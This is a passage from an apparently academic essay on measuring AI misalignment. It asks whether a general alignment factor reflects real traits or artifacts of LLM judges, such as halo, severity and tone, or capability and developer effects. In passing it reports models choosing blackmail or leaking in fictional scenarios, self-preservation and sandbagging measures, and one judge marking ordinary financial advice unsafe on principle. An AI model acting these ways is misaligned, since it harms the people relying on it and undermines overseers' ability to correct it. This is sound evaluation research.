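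*LLM Judges as Raters*, a preprint by one independent researcher, measures halo more directly. Its 12 judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five competencies in a single call. Good writers do well on several competencies, so high correlations between the scores aren't evidence of halo on their own. The study therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty, then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on one competency, halo should make it do the same on the others. The correlation of these differences between competencies, called residual halo, ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judges, with a mean of 0.26.

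Six of the cheaper judges then scored each competency in a separate call. Their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it decreased for five of the six. About half of the residual halo therefore seems to come from scoring all the competencies in one call, while the other half remains even when the judge has no access to the other competencies' scores. Residual halo also does not capture any bias that all the judges share. If every judge gives higher scores to essays with long words, the statistical model treats long words as part of an essay's quality.

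People show halo too. In the audit, the judges showed less halo than trained human raters when both scored the same English essays on the same traits. The planned comparison had suggested the opposite, with a mean of 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the human raters, but the judges had scored different essays using different rubrics.

| English essays | Judges' median | First human rater | Second human rater |
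|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The audit found no credible evidence of more halo in the judges than in trained people, and it treats the question as unresolved. The human raters' halo figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model covered only people, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also covered the judges. Because the figures depend so much on the analysis, we can't apply a residual halo figure from essays to misalignment scores. Even if the judges showed no more halo than trained people, that wouldn't be very reassuring, because the method shares in human data are so large.

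Judges can also mix up criteria in ways that aren't halo. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges read replies from GPT-4o-mini and answer six yes-or-no questions in one prompt, covering refusal, safety, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity. When the researchers read some of the output of one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found several cases where it mentioned a safety problem under helpfulness or warnings but still marked the reply as safe. The judge had put the problem under the wrong heading, whereas halo should have lowered the safety verdict too.

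### A judge's lasting preferences

Separate calls can't remove a preference that the judge has in every call. The essay audit gives a rough idea of how large such preferences are. Every judge scored every Portuguese essay three times, so the variance in the total scores could be split by source.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same prompt | 13,716 | 56.7% |
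| Severity of the judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Particular judges' opinions of particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Differences between repeat scorings | 1,877 | 7.8% |
| Differences between prompts | 836 | 3.5% |
| Particular judges' opinions of particular prompts | 245 | 1.0% |

Suppose one judge scores all the essays on one prompt. Its severity is the same for every essay, so it drops out, as do the two rows about prompts. If the judge scores each essay many times, the differences between repeat scorings average out as well. The stable variance that remains is 17,187, of which 13,716 is what the judges agree on and 3,471 is this judge's own higher or lower opinion of particular essays. So about 20% of the stable variance between essays is specific to the judge.

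If trait scores had the same 20% share, and all of it entered every trait equally, the first component of ten unrelated traits would have 28% of the variance. But essays should be treated only as an analogy, for two reasons. Style is part of what an essay grader is supposed to assess, so a judge with unusual taste may have a legitimate view of the writing, whereas style doesn't change how deceptive an answer is. The 20% also comes from total scores, and a judge might give an essay a higher total because of one competency without raising the other four.

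A trait score is also an average over many answers, which removes most of the effect of a judge's preference for particular answers but not of its preference for a model's usual style. These reasons suggest that 20% is too high for trait scores. But the figure leaves out any preference the judges share, because the calculation counts shared preferences as differences between essays. Half of the 12 judges were Claude models, which makes shared preferences more likely.

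Judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch compared human ratings of essays, dialogues and chatbot answers with the judgments of language models and of cheaper classifiers that return only probabilities. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the automated judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. On one set of chatbot answers, agreement averaged 0.66 among the judges and 0.31 between the judges and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

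The researchers also looked at the errors that one of the classifiers, Jev, was most confident about. On these, the language model judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, while independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. More expensive models from the same companies repeated those errors. The pattern held whether the judges read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once, so it doesn't depend on joint scoring.

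Severity could explain part of this. On six of the seven datasets, Jev and all the language model judges gave lower average scores than the human raters, and judges that are strict in the same way will agree with one another. Noise in the human labels would have a similar effect. These results therefore don't measure judge overlap, the correlation between two judges' reactions to features other than the traits, but they make it unlikely that the overlap is close to zero.

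On some questions, though, the judges agree about as often as they would by chance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to Cronbach's alpha), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The six judges' alpha on safety was 0.60 for English replies to violent or criminal requests, but −0.04 for replies involving automated decisions about people or advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judges still gave the same verdict in 74% of comparisons in the second group, but only because most of the verdicts were "safe".

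Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception, marking most of these replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. If every subject model in a study gave financial advice, this principle would only make Haiku a harsher judge. But if some models declined, Haiku would mark down the others, possibly on many rubrics at once. A shared factor could then come from one judge's rule about what chatbots should do, even if tone didn't affect its scores.

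### Severity and the misalignment rate

Differences in severity are much easier to demonstrate than halo. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* had three judges score the same 400 answers from a model trained on risky financial advice. GPT-4o rated 9.85% of them misaligned, GPT-OSS 5.75%, and Llama 3.1 8B 0.50%. An earlier paper had reported about 21.5% for this model, but it used different answers and an older version of GPT-4o that was no longer available for the later study. The later study's author also labelled 100 of the answers by hand, mostly disputed and borderline cases. By those labels, GPT-4o was usually right when it called an answer misaligned but missed some misaligned answers, and Llama missed far more.

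The highest rate is about twenty times the lowest. This gap isn't evidence of halo, because judges that differed only in severity could produce the same three rates. All the answers also came from one subject model, so there are no differences between models to correlate.

However, a judge's severity can affect the correlations when researchers use misalignment rates instead of average scores. Suppose half of one model's answers score between 30 and 40 for alignment, and all of another model's answers score above 80. A judge that is ten points stricter lowers both averages by ten, which leaves the difference between the models unchanged. But if answers below 30 count as misaligned, the first model's misalignment rate rises by 50 percentage points, while the second model's doesn't change. If the first model is borderline on deception, power-seeking and flattery, all three of its rates rise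 together, so the constant in the score model no longer drops out of the correlations.

Researchers can check whether a result depends on the cut-off by moving it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) did so with 509,453 alignment scores that GPT-4o gave to models before and after a further round of training. At each of five cut-offs between 20 and 40, the direction of the change was the same in more than 96% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the choice of cut-off didn't produce the result, but it can't rule out that GPT-4o was reacting to tone, because all five analyses used the same scores.

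A judge's severity can also change during a study. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced version 4.5 as the judge in the essay audit, scores fell by an average of 133 points out of 1000. If researchers scored half of the essays with each version, this change alone would add a variance of (133/2)², or about 4,400, about a fifth of the new stable variance. In a study of misalignment, models scored after such an update would get worse scores on every trait, and the resulting general factor would reflect the date of scoring.

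The wording of the judge's instructions has a similar effect on at least some judges. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, asked eight judges to rate how relevant 3,498 passages were to search queries. They kept the rubric the same and varied the tone of the request around it from rude to extremely polite. Only one judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, showed a clear pattern, becoming stricter at both extremes. Across all the judges, a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1 never changed by more than 0.011 on average, although some passages changed places in the rankings. If every subject model's answers go to the judge with the same request, a shift in severity caused by the request's tone affects them all equally.

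### Changing only the tone of an answer

The most direct way to measure tone sensitivity is to rewrite an answer in another tone, without changing the behaviour it shows, and have the judge score it again. No published experiment appears to have done this for misalignment traits such as deception, power-seeking and manipulation, so we don't know how much a hostile tone changes those scores or whether it moves them all in the same direction.

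In the closest experiment, Vishnubhotla and colleagues took 300 replies that gave advice in regulated fields or made decisions about people, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten versions of each. Some versions were more enthusiastic, cautious, formal or conversational. Others changed the order or length, or left the verdict implicit. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to keep the facts and the core assessment the same. The table shows how often each judge gave matching verdicts on different versions of a reply.

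| Judge | Safety | Helpfulness | Explanation | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 76% | 64% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 90% | 78% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 74% | 99% |
| Command-A | 98% | 88% | 67% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98% | 93% | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 97% | 69% | 99% |

Four of the judges almost never changed their safety verdicts, but for at least some of them this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts agreed 99% of the time, yet its Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.13, because it called nearly everything safe and so left little room for disagreement. Gemini and Haiku used both verdicts more often, and their verdicts differed in 22% and 15% of comparisons, respectively.

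Some of those changes may be correct, since a shortened reply does contain less explanation and a cautious version of financial advice may be safer than an enthusiastic one. The results also combine all ten kinds of edit, so they can't show how much of the change came from tone. The researchers didn't have people check the edits thoroughly.

A friendlier tone can produce a general factor only if it raises the scores on several rubrics together, and even an unambiguous result on safety wouldn't show whether it does. If a friendlier version of a reply changes the safety verdict in one case and the helpfulness verdict in another, with no pattern, the changes are random error. All the replies also came from one subject model, so the experiment can't show how much models differ in friendliness.

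Other evidence makes it likely that judges react at least somewhat to an answer's manner. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who found that apologetic or verbose phrasing affects the verdicts of safety judges. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained one model on aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones, with no malicious content in either dataset. They then asked both models the usual eight questions. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, classified 54 of 918 coherent answers from the first model as misaligned (5.88%), and 47 of 1,039 from the second (4.52%). Those rates are close to the 4.01% that another group had reported for a model trained on deliberately bad code.

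Gupta and colleagues conclude that harmless training data can cause emergent misalignment. They may be right, but a judge that penalizes crude or strange answers could produce the same numbers. One could help distinguish the two explanations by rewriting the 101 answers in ordinary polite language, without changing what they recommend, and scoring them again.

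## A published general alignment factor and its rival explanations

A study published by Petrova and Burden in February 2026 is a good test case for these ideas because it reports a very strong general factor, one judge gave all the scores behind it, and the paper contains enough detail to check the arithmetic. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine providers on 37 behaviours and concluded that alignment is a unified construct, comparable to the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests.

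### From 904 scenarios to one component

The study used 904 scenarios in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attacks, corrigibility (accepting human correction and oversight) and scheming (secretly pursuing goals of one's own). Petrova and Burden generated some scenarios with Bloom, which uses language models to write test situations from a description of a behaviour. They found others with Petri, which automatically probes models for bad behaviour, and wrote the rest by hand. People reviewed all the machine-written scenarios.

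The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, received each conversation with pass and fail criteria written for that scenario, decided which criteria the subject model had met, and gave the conversation one score from 1 to 5. There were about 24 scenarios per behaviour and 24 models, for a total of almost 22,000 conversations.

The 37 trait scores had an average correlation of 0.540, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. The first component had an eigenvalue of 22.28 and explained 60.2% of the variance, compared with 7.8% for the second. Alpha was 0.978. In the parallel analysis, only the first eigenvalue exceeded 5.34, the 95th percentile for random data.

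Petrova and Burden acknowledge that 24 models are few for 37 behaviours, but they consider the result robust because several indicators agree. These indicators aren't independent, because alpha and the size of the first component both mostly reflect the average correlation between behaviours. If every pair of behaviours correlated at exactly 0.54, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 36 × 0.54 = 20.4, which is 55% of the variance, and alpha would be 0.98. The reported 60.2% is a little higher because the real correlations range from −0.26 to 0.94, and the first component gives more weight to the behaviours that correlate most.

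The parallel analysis shows that chance is a poor explanation, but it is weaker evidence that there is only one factor. The first component accounts for 22.28 of a total variance of 37, leaving 14.7 for all the others. A second component would need 36% of that remainder to pass the 5.34 threshold, so the analysis could easily miss a second dimension of moderate size.

### Four readings of the same average correlation

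The basic equation, *r* = τφ + μ, gives 0.54 for all of these combinations.

| Trait share τ | Method share μ | True trait correlation φ | Observed correlation *r* | Judge's part of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 56% |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 19% |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0% |

The first row includes no random error, but lowering τ to 0.36 would allow for 10% without changing the result. We can't use alpha or the parallel analysis to choose between the rows, because both depend only on the observed correlations.

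The highest correlations in the study count against the judge being the only cause. Deception and boundary erosion (giving way to gradually worsening requests) correlate at 0.936. If those two traits were unrelated, about 94% of the variance in each score would have to come from the judge's reaction to something else. Average scores for strategic deception run from 1.28 to 4.96, nearly the full scale, and its loading on the general factor is 0.963. Claude Opus 4.5 had the criteria for deception in its prompt, so it is unlikely to have failed some models and praised others almost entirely because of their manner. It is much more plausible that the traits really are correlated and that the judge added substantially to the correlation.

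### Checking the judge against people

Petrova and Burden had 50 people rate 50 conversations, and each conversation got five ratings. The judge had given 12 of the conversations a 5, 8 a 1 or 2, and 30 a 3 or 4. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human ratings. The choice of conversations probably didn't inflate this correlation, as picking cases from both ends of a scale can, because 30 of the 50 were borderline. The judge's scores in this sample had a standard deviation of at most about 1.3, compared with 1.39 in a larger set of about 450 conversations.

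This is good evidence that the judge can distinguish good conversations from bad ones. But the general factor depends on how trait scores correlate across models, and a judge could make that distinction well while badly distorting those correlations.

Suppose the judge's scores for single conversations have a variance of 1, with 0.65 coming from what the model did in that conversation, 0.05 from lasting differences between models in the trait, 0.10 from the judge's reaction to each model's usual manner, and 0.20 from noise. The first two parts reflect behaviour and total 0.70, so the scores would correlate at √0.70, or about 0.84, with a perfect record of the behaviour.

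Averaging 24 conversations per trait shrinks the parts that vary between conversations to 0.85 / 24 = 0.035. The trait and the reaction to manner stay at 0.05 and 0.10, so the method share is 0.10 / 0.185 = 0.54. This judge would match the published human agreement and produce the published average correlation even if all the traits were unrelated.

These shares are invented but plausible. The models' overall averages in the study have a variance of 0.22, about 11% of the variance of single scores in the larger set. Something common to all the behaviours accounts for that share, and we can't tell from the human ratings how much of it is manner. The ratings cover only one or two conversations per behaviour and about two per model. The raters may also have reacted to tone, which would have raised their agreement with the judge.

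Petrova and Burden also compared the criteria selected by the judge with those selected by the majority of raters, using F1, which is 1 when two lists match perfectly and 0 when they have nothing in common. F1 was 0.69 for the pass criteria and 0.11 for the fail criteria. For example, F1 would be 0.11 if the raters selected 20 fail criteria and the judge selected 16, with two in common. The website that accompanies the study, *Alignment Leaderboard*, gives 0.66 and 0.33, and attributes the lower figure to the rarity of fail criteria.

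So people and the judge often reached similar verdicts for different reasons. We would expect this if the judge formed an overall impression first and then chose criteria to fit it. But the cause could also be unclear criteria or a confusing rating interface, as Petrova and Burden suggest.

Petrova and Burden also had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescore the larger set, and the new scores correlated with those of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.77 and 0.72. All three judges rated Claude models higher than the others, by 0.34 to 0.39 points. This is fair evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't favour its own family more than other judges do. Petrova and Burden argue that the difference in quality must also be real, because judges from other companies wouldn't share a preference for Claude's style. But judges from different companies share many errors, so they might share this preference too. The larger set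 also can't have been typical of the benchmark, where the three Claude models lead the rest by 0.93 points on average.

The judge scored only one behaviour per conversation, which limits the halo effect that comes from giving several scores in one reading. Criteria written for a single scenario, such as whether the model refuses to polish flawed financial projections, should also leave less room for general impressions.

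### What the loadings suggest

Higher scores mean better behaviour on every trait, so a high sycophancy score means that the model resists flattering the user.

| Behaviour | Average score | Gap between best and worst model | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 2.96 | 3.68 | 0.963 |
| Long-horizon sabotage | 3.12 | 3.68 | 0.928 |
| Sycophancy | 3.07 | 2.44 | 0.885 |
| Privacy protection | 2.56 | 3.78 | 0.809 |
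| Harmful content | 4.65 | 1.00 | 0.663 |
| Prefill attacks | 3.17 | 2.96 | 0.493 |
| Corrigibility | 4.60 | 0.72 | 0.468 |
| Evaluation awareness | 4.83 | 0.60 | 0.365 |

Two behaviours load even lower: sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) at 0.232, and self-preservation at −0.113.

If the judge added the same number of points for a pleasant manner on every rubric, those points would explain the largest share of the variance on rubrics where scores otherwise vary little, such as evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness would then have one of the highest loadings, but it has one of the lowest. If we take a quarter of the gap as a rough standard deviation, a model one standard deviation above average on the general factor scores about 0.9 points higher on strategic deception and about 0.05 points higher on evaluation awareness.

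A ceiling effect explains some of this difference, because a model that already averages 4.83 can't gain much from being likeable. It doesn't explain the result for prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer, because the average there is only 3.17, yet the loading is 0.493. But these attacks partly dictate the model's manner, so we might expect a lower loading even if the judge was reacting to manner.

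Self-preservation is better evidence. If the method share were 0.54 on every rubric, self-preservation would have a loading of about 0.74. Its observed loading is −0.113, and with 24 models, sampling error allows for values between roughly −0.5 and 0.3. So either manner affects the judge's scores much less on this rubric, or a real negative relationship cancels the effect. In one scenario, the model is asked whether it would want its kill switch removed. Manner may have little effect on the score when the answer is a plain statement for or against.

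Petrova and Burden interpret the negative loading as a possible tension between self-preservation and general alignment, but the data are too weak to show one. The most negative correlation between self-preservation and another behaviour is −0.26, and with 24 models any correlation between about −0.4 and 0.4 is compatible with zero. Petrova and Burden also write that models with high general scores show less self-preservation. But a 5 on their rubric means supporting the kill switch, so a negative loading would mean that these models show slightly more self-preservation.

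Sycophancy loads at 0.885, in the same direction as coercive persuasion at 0.907. A simple preference for warmth is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but this isn't evidence against a halo effect.

The scoring instructions make every trait's score depend partly on tone. To earn a 5 on any behaviour, a model must keep appropriate boundaries "while remaining helpful and respectful." An honest but curt model could therefore lose a point on all 37 behaviours even if the judge follows the instructions correctly.

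An artifact might also load most heavily on behaviours whose scores depend on impressions, but the loadings fit this pattern only loosely. The eight non-manipulation behaviours have the highest average loading, 0.907, while safe use of tools, which seems easier to check, has 0.578. But privacy has 0.927, and whether a model disclosed someone's personal information also seems fairly easy to check.

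### Capability as a common cause

Another rival explanation, besides the judge, is that more capable models do better on most of the scenarios. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found this problem in many earlier safety benchmarks. They gave 26 chat models a capability score, which was the first principal component of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and explained 71% of the variance. They then correlated this score with results on safety benchmarks, including MT-Bench (0.79) and Chatbot Arena (0.62), two common measures of whether a model's answers match human preferences. They warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

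For 19 of their models, Petrova and Burden correlated the general factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many capability tests. The correlation was 0.72, well above Ren and colleagues' 0.40 cutoff for a low correlation. Capability could therefore account for about 52% of the variance in the general factor.

If capability affects the traits only through the general factor, adjusting for capability would lower the average correlation between traits from 0.54 to about 0.36, and the first component would still explain about 38% of the remaining variance. With only 19 models, the general factor's correlation with capability could plausibly be from 0.4 to 0.9, so the remaining average correlation between traits could be from about 0.5 down to 0.2. Capability probably explains much of the correlation between traits, but it's unlikely to explain all of it.

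Some of the capability effect could also come from how the judge scores answers. More capable models usually write clearer, more polished answers, and if the judge scores polished answers higher on every rubric, the general factor will correlate with capability even if capable models don't behave any better. Subtracting capability would then also remove some of the judge's effect.

Other studies don't find such a close link. In *PropensityBench* (2025), safety correlated at only about 0.10 with a model's ranking by human voters. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that among 21 models, the more capable ones more often chose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. The rank correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −0.44, but it shrank to −0.16 after they expanded the panel to 40 models.

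The difference may lie in the scenarios. In Petrova and Burden's business-plan test for sycophancy, the business spends $150 to win a customer who will pay $60. A model has to detect that the business loses money before it can avoid flattering the business's owner.

### Developers and their model families

A developer that invests heavily in alignment probably trains against deception, manipulation and privacy violations together. Its models would then do well on all three even if training against one had no effect on the others. Petrova and Burden list this as a possible explanation for the general alignment factor.

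The general factor in the published results could largely reflect differences between providers. From the published averages, we can calculate that differences between the nine providers account for about 85% of the variance in overall scores. If the provider made no difference, groups of these sizes would still account for about 35% by chance. The three Anthropic models near the top and the three Mistral models at the bottom together contribute about two thirds of the variance.

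The sample is therefore closer to nine independent cases than to 24. The first eigenvalue is still too large to be due to chance, since the largest eigenvalue from a random table with only nine rows would be around 10. But the individual loadings may depend heavily on what a few companies did.

Wang and colleagues also found large differences between developers. After they adjusted for capability, the developer still accounted for about a third of the variation in models' ranks for avoiding blackmail or leaking, and more than half for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Among models from the same developer, capability and safety had almost no consistent relationship. They stress that the panel was small and that these results don't establish causation.

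The contrast between the best and worst providers also appears in other studies. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a safety score of 0.89 and Mistral Large 0.17. In Wang and colleagues' blackmail and leaking scenarios, Mistral Large chose one of the harmful actions in 85% of its decisions. A second grader's scores for the models in these scenarios had a correlation of 0.97 with the first grader's. Mistral's low scores in Petrova and Burden's study therefore seem unlikely to come only from Claude Opus 4.5 scoring its style harshly.

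If a factor comes from developers' habits, whether to call it real depends on how it is used. It could help predict an untested trait in another model from the same developers, as long as their habits stay the same. But it wouldn't mean that training a model to be honest also makes it less likely to seek power.

### Overlapping behaviours and shared pressure

Some of the 37 behaviours are nearly the same, such as deception, resistance to deception, strategic deception and lying by omission. Strategic deception correlates at 0.932 with deception and 0.934 with resistance to manipulation. Correlations this high between near-synonyms are weak evidence on whether alignment as a whole is unified, but they raise the average correlation and strengthen the first component.

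Many of the scenarios also share a format, in which a simulated user starts with an innocent request and then escalates, claims authority or appeals to emotion. A model that resists a persistent user would do well on sycophancy, boundary erosion and privacy. This resistance to pressure would be useful, but it is much narrower than alignment and might not predict what a model does when it works alone on a long task.

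### Results from benchmarks with different scorers

If alignment formed one strong dimension, we would expect a single factor to fit the combined results of separate benchmarks well. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly, while three factors explained 77%. The researchers interpreted the three factors as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and caution about harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

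However, each benchmark kept its own scoring method, and the factors line up closely with those methods.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How they score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | General language model as judge |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Language model fine-tuned for the task |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | BLEURT, a model that compares an answer with reference answers |
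| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Searching for set phrases |

AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench all test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but neither of the first two belongs to the same factor as HarmBench. AdvBench shares a factor with the only other benchmark scored by searching for set phrases. The scoring method may therefore have helped to create these factors. If so, the study has the opposite problem from Petrova and Burden's, because different scorers could be splitting one trait into several.

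*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for suspicion. Across 53 models, benchmarks for the same safety concept often produced quite different rankings. In some cases, benchmarks with the same design, including the same scoring format, correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept.

Two further studies found more than one dimension. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused data from Ren and colleagues for nine benchmarks that don't simply track capability. Apart from three jailbreak tests, many had very low correlations with one another. Selecting these benchmarks removed capability as a common cause, so we should expect lower correlations than in a mixed set.

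In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), researchers used prompts or further training to give different traits to 73 to 89 versions of each of three models. They found three factors, which were very similar in all three models. Versions of one model have the same developer, so differences between developers can't create a general factor among them.

On the other side, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that refusals of many kinds of harmful request form a single dimension in a multilingual benchmark. The leading eigenvalue is 7.37 times the next, close to the ratio of 7.7 in Petrova and Burden's data. But every item in the benchmark measures refusal, so a single dimension is less surprising than it would be for 37 behaviours.

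### What the released scores could settle

Petrova and Burden released their scenarios and the score for every conversation, so other researchers can test several of the rival explanations without rerunning any models.

Splitting each behaviour's 24 or so scenarios into halves and comparing the resulting trait scores would give the random error share, and therefore the sum of τ and μ. If the factor mostly disappeared after subtracting each provider's average, or after leaving out Anthropic and Mistral, differences between providers would be its main source, although the judge might be reacting to a style that a provider's models share. Merging the near-synonyms and dropping behaviours near the top of the scale would show how much the choice of 37 behaviours matters.

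The scenario records also include each scenario's source, so researchers could correlate one trait's scores on hand-written scenarios with another trait's scores on scenarios from Bloom. If those correlations were much lower than the correlations between traits within each source, the way the scenarios were made would be part of why the traits correlate.

None of these analyses can separate the judge's influence from the traits, because Claude Opus 4.5 gave all the scores. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescored about one conversation for every two combinations of model and behaviour, far too few for reliable trait scores. Estimating μ would require new scores for the whole table, from a second judge or a method that doesn't use a judge.

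## Scoring the same traits with more than one method

Campbell and Fiske addressed the problem of a single method by proposing that every trait be measured with every method. For misalignment, this means that two judges, or a judge and some other method, score all the subject models on all the traits. With ten traits and two judges, each subject model gets 20 trait scores, which gives 190 pairwise correlations across the models. Ten of these show how well the two judges agree on the same trait. Another 90 are same-judge correlations, between different traits scored by one judge. The other 90 are cross-judge correlations, between different traits scored by different judges. A multitrait-multimethod study compares the averages of these three groups.

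### What each correlation contains

Suppose judges A and B have the same trait share τ and the same method share μ. Their deception scores for a subject model contain the same real deceptiveness, but each judge has its own reaction to the model's tone and its own random error. The judge overlap ψ is the correlation between the two reactions. Multiplying the scores out as before gives

judge agreement on one trait = τ + μψ

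same-judge correlation = τφ + μ

cross-judge correlation = τφ + μψ

The table uses a trait share of 0.60, a method share of 0.30 and a true trait correlation (φ) of 0.40. The last column shows the φ an analyst would calculate by assuming the judges' reactions are unrelated.

| Judge overlap ψ | Judge agreement | Same-judge correlation | Cross-judge correlation | Inferred φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
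| 0 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the judges react to tone in unrelated ways, so their agreement of 0.60 equals the trait share. Dividing the cross-judge correlation by this agreement gives 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.40, the true correlation. The same-judge correlation is 0.30 higher than the cross-judge one, and that difference is the method share. A study with only one judge would have reported 0.54 and couldn't have separated the trait and method contributions.

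In the second row, the judges share half of their reaction. The same calculation now gives a trait share of 0.75, a method share of 0.15 and a φ of 0.52. All three estimates are wrong, but none looks suspicious. The shared reaction to tone also makes the judges agree better than before, and researchers often report good agreement as evidence that scores are valid. If the traits were unrelated, this analyst would infer a correlation of 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20 between them. For ten such traits, the first component would still explain 28% of the variance after the correction.

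The three correlations aren't enough to calculate the overlap, because they depend on four unknowns. The results in the second row would also fit unrelated traits, with a trait share of 0.36, a method share of 0.54 and an overlap of 0.72. Adding more language models to the panel doesn't solve this. If every judge lowers its scores for a hostile tone on every rubric, a hostile model loses points in every column, just as a generally misaligned model would.

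The results do set limits on φ and the method share, provided the judges' reactions aren't negatively related. In the second row, φ can be at most 0.52 and the method share must be at least 0.15. A large gap between the same-judge and cross-judge correlations is therefore good evidence of an artifact. A small gap could mean that the first judge barely reacts to tone, or that the second judge reacts in the same way. Because judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes, a second language model is a weak second method unless researchers have some evidence that the two judges react differently.

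Campbell and Fiske proposed that agreement between judges on a trait should be clearly above zero and should exceed the correlations between different traits, whether scored by different judges or by the same judge. In the score model, agreement exceeds the same-judge correlation only when τ(1 − φ) is larger than μ(1 − ψ). This test becomes easier to pass as the judges' reactions overlap more, because μ(1 − ψ) shrinks. Suppose the traits are unrelated, the trait share is 0.36 and the method share is 0.54. Independent judges then fail the test because their agreement is 0.36 and the same-judge correlation is 0.54. If the judges' overlap is 0.72, their agreement rises to 0.75 and they pass.

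If both judges read the same answers, a subject model that happened to give unusually deceptive answers in the sample gets a worse deception score from both. This raises the judges' agreement on deception but not the cross-judge correlations between different traits, so the inferred φ is too low. Giving each judge a separate set of answers avoids this problem but requires generating twice as many answers.

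### Averaging a panel of judges

Many studies use several judges but average their scores, which discards the comparison between judges. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose a version that needs fewer judge calls, in which the judges take turns and each scores an equal share of the answers. They tested it with five subject models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, using the same number of judge calls for each scheme. A single judge chosen at random disagreed with the full panel about which model ranked first 51% of the time. Rotating the judges reduced this to 20%.

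Rotation cancels the average differences between judges, including differences in severity. But as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, any bias the whole panel shares stays in the panel's average.

Averaging scores across judges may do very little to correct an inflated general factor. If μ is the variance of one judge's reaction and ψ is the correlation between judges' reactions, the average reaction of *K* judges has a variance of μ(1 + (*K* − 1)ψ) / *K*. With μ at 0.30 and ψ at 0.5, three judges reduce this variance from 0.30 to 0.20. Averaging also reduces random error, and this raises the correlations between traits, offsetting part of the benefit. If the error is independent between judges, the correlation between two traits in the worked example falls only from 0.54 to 0.53 with three judges, and to 0.52 with an unlimited number. If the judges' reactions were unrelated, three judges would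 lower it to 0.46, and an unlimited number would lower it to the true value of 0.40.

### Several informants in personality research

Personality psychologists have had a similar dispute about a general factor. They usually describe people using the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. When one person does the rating, scores on these traits tend to correlate in the socially desirable direction. Musek proposed in 2007 that a single factor, the "Big One", accounts for these correlations. Rushton and Irwing soon afterwards extracted a similar factor from published meta-analyses.

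Biesanz and West had already reported contrary evidence in 2004, using ratings of people by themselves, their peers and their parents. The five traits correlated when the same kind of informant rated them, but were nearly uncorrelated across different kinds of informant. Anusic and colleagues (2009) likewise attributed much of the general pattern in one person's ratings to halo. Rushton and colleagues, however, analysed ratings of adolescents by themselves, their parents and their teachers, and still found a general factor after allowing for informant effects.

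In these equations, the correlation across informants includes both the real relationship, τφ, and the shared reaction, μψ. If neither is negative, a correlation near zero means both must be small, which is strong evidence against a general factor. A substantial correlation could come from either, so the design is better at refuting a general factor than at confirming one.

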